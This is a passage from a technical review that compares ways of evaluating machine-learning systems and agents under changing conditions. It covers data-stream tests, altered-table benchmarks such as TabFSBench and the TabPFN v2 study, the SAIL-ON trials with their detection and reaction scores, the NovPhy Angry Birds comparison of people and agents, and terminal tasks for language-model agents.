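No method was best on every dataset. iCaRL, which keeps a small store of old examples, made by far the fewest errors on room occupancy but did worse than the plain network on insects. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had the lowest error of these five methods on electricity prices and the highest on air quality. EWC limits changes to the weights that mattered for earlier data. It did about as well as the plain network but took roughly twice the computation.

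The table doesn't measure how well EWC, or continual learning in general, achieves its own goal. Researchers in continual learning usually measure how well a model still does on everything it has seen, whereas this test measures only how well it does on the next window. A forest monitor could perfectly preserve what it learned last winter, but this wouldn't improve its score until winter returned.

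Training on old data can even make a model less accurate. A decision tree trained on the first 11 windows from one Beijing station had a loss of 0.347 on window 12, compared with 0.299 for a tree trained only on windows 7 to 11. Zhou's assumption that recent data resemble current data held in this case. The team also shuffled two of the streams to remove the effect of time. The loss then fell steadily, whereas it had jumped at several points in the original order.

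Cleaning the data did not always help. A single rainfall reading of 999,990, in a column that normally runs from 0 to 100, sent a neural network's loss towards infinity and roughly tripled a decision tree's. Outlier detectors can catch such an error, but they also flagged the real Beijing flood of July 2012. Removing outliers before training reduced the loss on air-quality data but not on room-occupancy data. In another Beijing dataset, filling in three columns that were often empty worked about as well as dropping them.

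Unlike dynamic regret, these losses are not measured against the best sequence of models in hindsight, so a high loss may mean that the method is poor or that no method could have predicted the stream. The test also supplies every correct answer after each window, and a forest monitor rarely gets such complete feedback.

### One table before the change, another after it

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* covers all four of Zhou's changes, but it compares two fixed situations instead of following a change over time. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels without further training. The paper compares it with six other models. The table shows average ranks among the seven, where 1 is best.

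| Change | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost | XGBoost | Simple neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 1.8 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Features | 4.06 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 4.00 |
| Distribution | 4.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| Objective | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| Average | 3.53 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 5.01 |

CatBoost and XGBoost, both boosted-tree models, rank slightly ahead overall. TabPFN v2 is close behind only because of the row for new classes. Without that row, its average rank would be 4.1, compared with 2.6 for CatBoost.

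That row is also the weakest evidence in the table. The evaluators left one class out of the training data at a time and treated a model's low confidence as a sign of a new class, but no model had to learn that class. On the four datasets, TabPFN v2 had an AUROC of 51%, 52%, 53% and 67%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. In the paper's results, the simple neural network did better than TabPFN v2 on two of the datasets, contrary to the claim in the text that TabPFN v2 did best on all four.

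**Features.** The evaluators removed columns from the test data and concluded that TabPFN v2 is especially vulnerable to this. Their results support that conclusion only on tasks with two classes. With 60% of the columns gone, TabPFN v2's accuracy on those tasks fell from 85% to 64%, while CatBoost's fell from 87% to 71%. When the task was to predict a number, TabPFN v2's error rose from 0.93 to 1.18, while CatBoost's doubled from 0.90 to 1.82. TabPFN v2 ignores columns that appear only in the test data, so readings from new sensors would not affect its accuracy.

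**Distribution.** On nine datasets, XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate shift and concept shift, though its lead was smaller under covariate shift. Each test has one training distribution and one test distribution, so it resembles the single change from summer to winter that Zhou considers the simpler case.

**Objective.** Nothing changes in this test. The evaluators scored the models on accuracy, AUROC, F1 and balanced accuracy, using data without any shift. TabPFN v2 did comparatively badly on F1 and balanced accuracy, which give more weight to rare classes. These results help with choosing a model, but they don't address Zhou's problem, which is how to move an existing model from one goal to another.

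The evaluators also write that RandomForest, an older tree-based method, consistently outperforms TabPFN v2. But RandomForest's average rank of 3.93 is worse than TabPFN v2's, and even that figure looks too favourable. It includes a rank of 1.78 for changing features, where ranking the models by their published scores gives RandomForest about 5.1.

### Missing columns and mismatched training data

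*TabFSBench* tests 24 models, including language models, on 12 datasets with missing columns. It removes a single column, or several in order of relevance or at random. It then fills each gap with the column's average from the training data, or with its most common value if the column contains categories. In general, the more important the missing columns were, the more performance fell, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models that did well with complete data also tended to do well with missing columns.

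Language models adapted to tables lost the least accuracy. With 60% of the columns removed, one of them, TabLLM, lost 6 percentage points on two-class tasks, while XGBoost lost 26. A small loss doesn't imply high accuracy, though, because a model that always gave the most common answer would lose nothing.

The most extreme version of the test removes every column. All rows then look the same, so a model that gives one answer per input must give them all the same answer, and its accuracy depends only on which answer it gives.

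The benchmark keeps the model fixed, so it measures how well a model tolerates the loss of sensors. In practice, a developer would still have the old training records and could train a new model on the sensors that remain. Methods such as Hou and Zhou's are also meant to recover from the loss. The experimenters left out added columns because these generally don't lower performance, but part of Zhou's problem is to make good use of a new sensor, which a model can fail to do even if its performance doesn't drop.

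Guo's work on semi-supervised learning concerns a mismatch between the labelled and unlabelled training data. Suppose a forester has 100 plots labelled as healthy or blighted, and 10,000 unlabelled plots, some damaged by an unknown pest. A common approach is to have the model label the unlabelled plots and then train on those labels. The model may label pest damage as blight, and training on these errors may make it worse.

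### A hidden change in the middle of a trial

A comparison of two tables can't show how long a system takes to recover, which matters a great deal in open-world AI. SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme that ended in 2023, therefore tested agents on long sequences of tasks, such as games of Monopoly or levels of Angry Birds. Holder and colleagues describe a typical trial:

1. The agent and a baseline agent learn the ordinary version of the task. The baseline is a strong player with no means of adapting to a change.
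2. Both begin the trial under ordinary conditions.
3. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators change the world.
4. The evaluators record when the agent reports the change and how well both agents perform afterwards.

The evaluators repeat this many times and introduce the change at different points. The agent can learn during a trial but starts afresh in the next one.

SAIL-ON also separated the ten teams that designed agents from the six that designed the tests. Holder and colleagues explain that in earlier work the same people had often done both, so the changes were not really a surprise. However, reviewers outside the programme cannot easily check results that depend on hidden changes.

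Even so, the agents had some advance knowledge of the changes. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues assume that each agent has been told that exactly one change occurs per trial. The agent does not know when the change will come or what it will be, but it can stop looking for another after the first. The underwater vehicle in Langley's example has no assurance that only one change will occur.

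### Scores for detection and reaction

In SAIL-ON, an agent *correctly detects* a change if it raises an alarm after the change and none before it. If, in ten trials, an agent raises a false alarm once, raises no alarm twice, and raises its first alarm after the change seven times, it has correctly detected 70% of the changes and has a false alarm rate of 10%. The programme also measured the average delay, using only trials in which the agent correctly detected the change. An agent that notices only the most obvious changes can therefore have a short average delay.

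Pinto and colleagues' tests with Angry Birds show why ordinary accuracy is misleading here. One agent never correctly detected a certain change and had an accuracy of 16%. Another correctly detected a different change in 54% of trials but had an accuracy of 14%, because it usually took more than 50 levels to notice the change, and each of those levels counted as an error.

For performance after the change, Holder and colleagues give two formulas. Let $P_\alpha$ be the agent's performance and $P_\beta$ the baseline's. The *reaction score* (NRP) and the *improvement score* (PTI) are

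$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}.$$

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. The reaction score is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$, so the agent reaches three quarters of the baseline's original level. The improvement score is $0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67$, where 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline. Evaluators can also calculate these scores for only the first or last 10% of the tasks after the change, to see whether the agent recovered quickly or only in the end.

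Both scores are worth reporting. If the agent won 6% of its games after the change and the baseline won 3%, the improvement score would still be 0.67, but the reaction score would be only 0.075. If the change made the game easier, so that both agents won 95% of their games without adapting, the reaction score would be 1.19 and the improvement score would be 0.5.

Published reaction scores are not always comparable, because Pinto and colleagues use the same name for a different formula. Their formula divides the agent's later performance by the sum of that performance and the baseline's earlier performance. In the first example, this gives $0.60/(0.80 + 0.60) = 0.43$. An agent that fully recovers to the baseline's earlier level scores 1 under the formula of Holder and colleagues but 0.5 under this one.

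An agent's improvement score also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment in which an agent collects materials and crafts a pogo stick. Experimenters can change the layout, the objects, the recipes, the available actions or their effects and costs, and can combine these changes. Flipping the layout is a novelty for an agent that has memorised it, but perhaps not for one that finds its way with a distance sensor. Goel and colleagues therefore want to compare an adaptive agent with a baseline of similar abilities, because otherwise a high score might only reflect a better sensor.

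### Noticing a change and coping with it

In SAIL-ON, good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Holder and colleagues partly explain this by noting that some agents did well because their approach never relied on the detail that changed. For example, an agent that always recalculates a shot from the current picture may not need to notice that a block has moved. Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent has to balance the resources it uses for detection and for adaptation.

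An agent can also detect a change but fail to adapt to it. In the tests by Pinto and colleagues, one change made Angry Birds much harder. Agent A correctly detected it in 84% of trials, after about nine levels on average, but scored no points on the changed levels. Agent B correctly detected it in every trial, just as quickly, and had an improvement score of 0.74 towards the end.

Identifying the type of change did not help the SAIL-ON agents much either. This is evidence against the view that diagnosis is essential, though perhaps only when the diagnosis uses the programme's eight broad categories. An underwater vehicle that has to choose a new heading could use the strength and direction of the current, but it gains little from knowing only that "the environment" has changed.

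Holder and colleagues also stress that games differ from perception tasks. A player can try an action and see what happens, but an image classifier needs someone to give it the right label. The finding about detection may therefore not apply to a forest monitor, which has to notice unfamiliar plots before it can ask an expert to visit them.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared how well 47 people and 11 agents handled such changes in Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combined eight changes, one for each type in the SAIL-ON hierarchy, with five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. The changed levels were designed so that the old solution no longer worked and no solution could avoid the change.

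The participants were not experienced players and had only four changed levels per trial, while the agents had 40. People detected 96% of the changes, almost always on the first changed level. Among the agents that had to detect changes, the best did so in about 45% of trials, although this only required detecting that its usual solution had stopped working.

Gamage and colleagues told the seven learning agents when the change occurred, so for these agents the test measured only adaptation. Three of the seven used a DQN, a neural network that estimates how good each possible shot is. The first stayed fixed, the second kept training after the change, and the third had an added component for adapting to novelty. The table gives the pass rate in the second half of the changed levels for six of the eight changes.

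| Change | People | Fixed DQN | DQN with further training | DQN with adaptation component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
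| Gravity is upside down | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The adaptation component helped a great deal with the fan and the magnetic objects, but not with the storm. The complete failures in the last two rows happened because the agents calculated their shots with a ready-made planner that assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, and their design didn't let them revise it. An agent that fired at random passed 3% of the levels with inverted gravity, more than any of the learning agents.

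With magnetic objects, people did better than the best agent over the same number of levels. The agent's reported figure is slightly higher than people's, but it comes from the 21st to 40th changed levels, while theirs comes from the third and fourth.

The human results suggest that detecting a change matters more in some tasks than in others. In one task, the game's upward air current became stronger and players had to adjust their aim slightly, and they adapted equally well whether or not they reported a change. In some other tasks, people who took longer to notice the change tended to do worse.

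### Language-model agents

The SAIL-ON and NovPhy results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from game-playing programs of 2023 or earlier. Even in 2025, Holder and colleagues discussed language models only as a promising direction for future research.

In the newer terminal tasks of Singh and colleagues, language models had an average success rate of 84.1% before the change and 53.4% after it on one set of tasks. If the first rate serves as the baseline, the reaction score is $53.4/84.1$, or 0.63. An improvement score would need a second, non-adaptive agent on the changed tasks.

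Like NovPhy, this test changes something that the usual solution needs. But each changed task stands alone, so it doesn't show whether an agent would do better next time. The test also doesn't separate detection from reaction, since an agent that notices the problem and stops gets the same score as one that never noticed it.

The changes are unannounced, but they may not be very novel. A language model was probably trained on many discussions of read-only directories, whereas the planner in NovPhy had no knowledge of upside-down gravity. Goel and colleagues do not count a change as novel to an agent that can work out what it needs from existing knowledge. The drop in success is therefore better evidence of how well agents check their assumptions during a task than of how well they learn something new.

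### Which claims each kind of test can support

The designs differ in where the change comes from, who knew about it and whether the system could respond.

| Test | Source of the change | Who could know it beforehand | Whether the system can update | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded streams | Mostly real | Anyone, since the data are public | Yes, with correct answers after each window | Open-environment machine learning, for drift and changing features |
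| Altered tables | Mostly injected | The evaluators, who also run the models | No | OOD generalization, and the rejection of unseen classes |
| SAIL-ON trials | Injected | The evaluators, but not the agents' designers | Yes, within a trial | Open-world AI |
| Terminal tasks | Injected | The designers of the test | The agent can revise its plan | Open-world AI, for a single unannounced obstacle |

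A good result in one row does not carry over to another. A method that does well on recorded streams may need to see the correct answers for several windows of data before it recovers, which would be too slow for an underwater vehicle with fouled propellers. An agent that does well in SAIL-ON has coped with one sudden change, after which the environment stayed the same, so it may still fail under years of slow drift. The table tests don't measure recovery, because the models have no chance to learn from the change.

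Another weakness of recorded streams is that their changes, though mostly real, have already happened, so a developer can adjust a method until it handles them. Forecasters avoid this problem by committing to a prediction before the event. Similarly, a developer could freeze a forest monitor's code in spring, including its rules for updating, and then test it on the following year's readings. The monitor could still adapt, and it would face real changes that nobody had seen in advance. But the forest might go for years without a new pest, so the test might not show how the monitor handles one.
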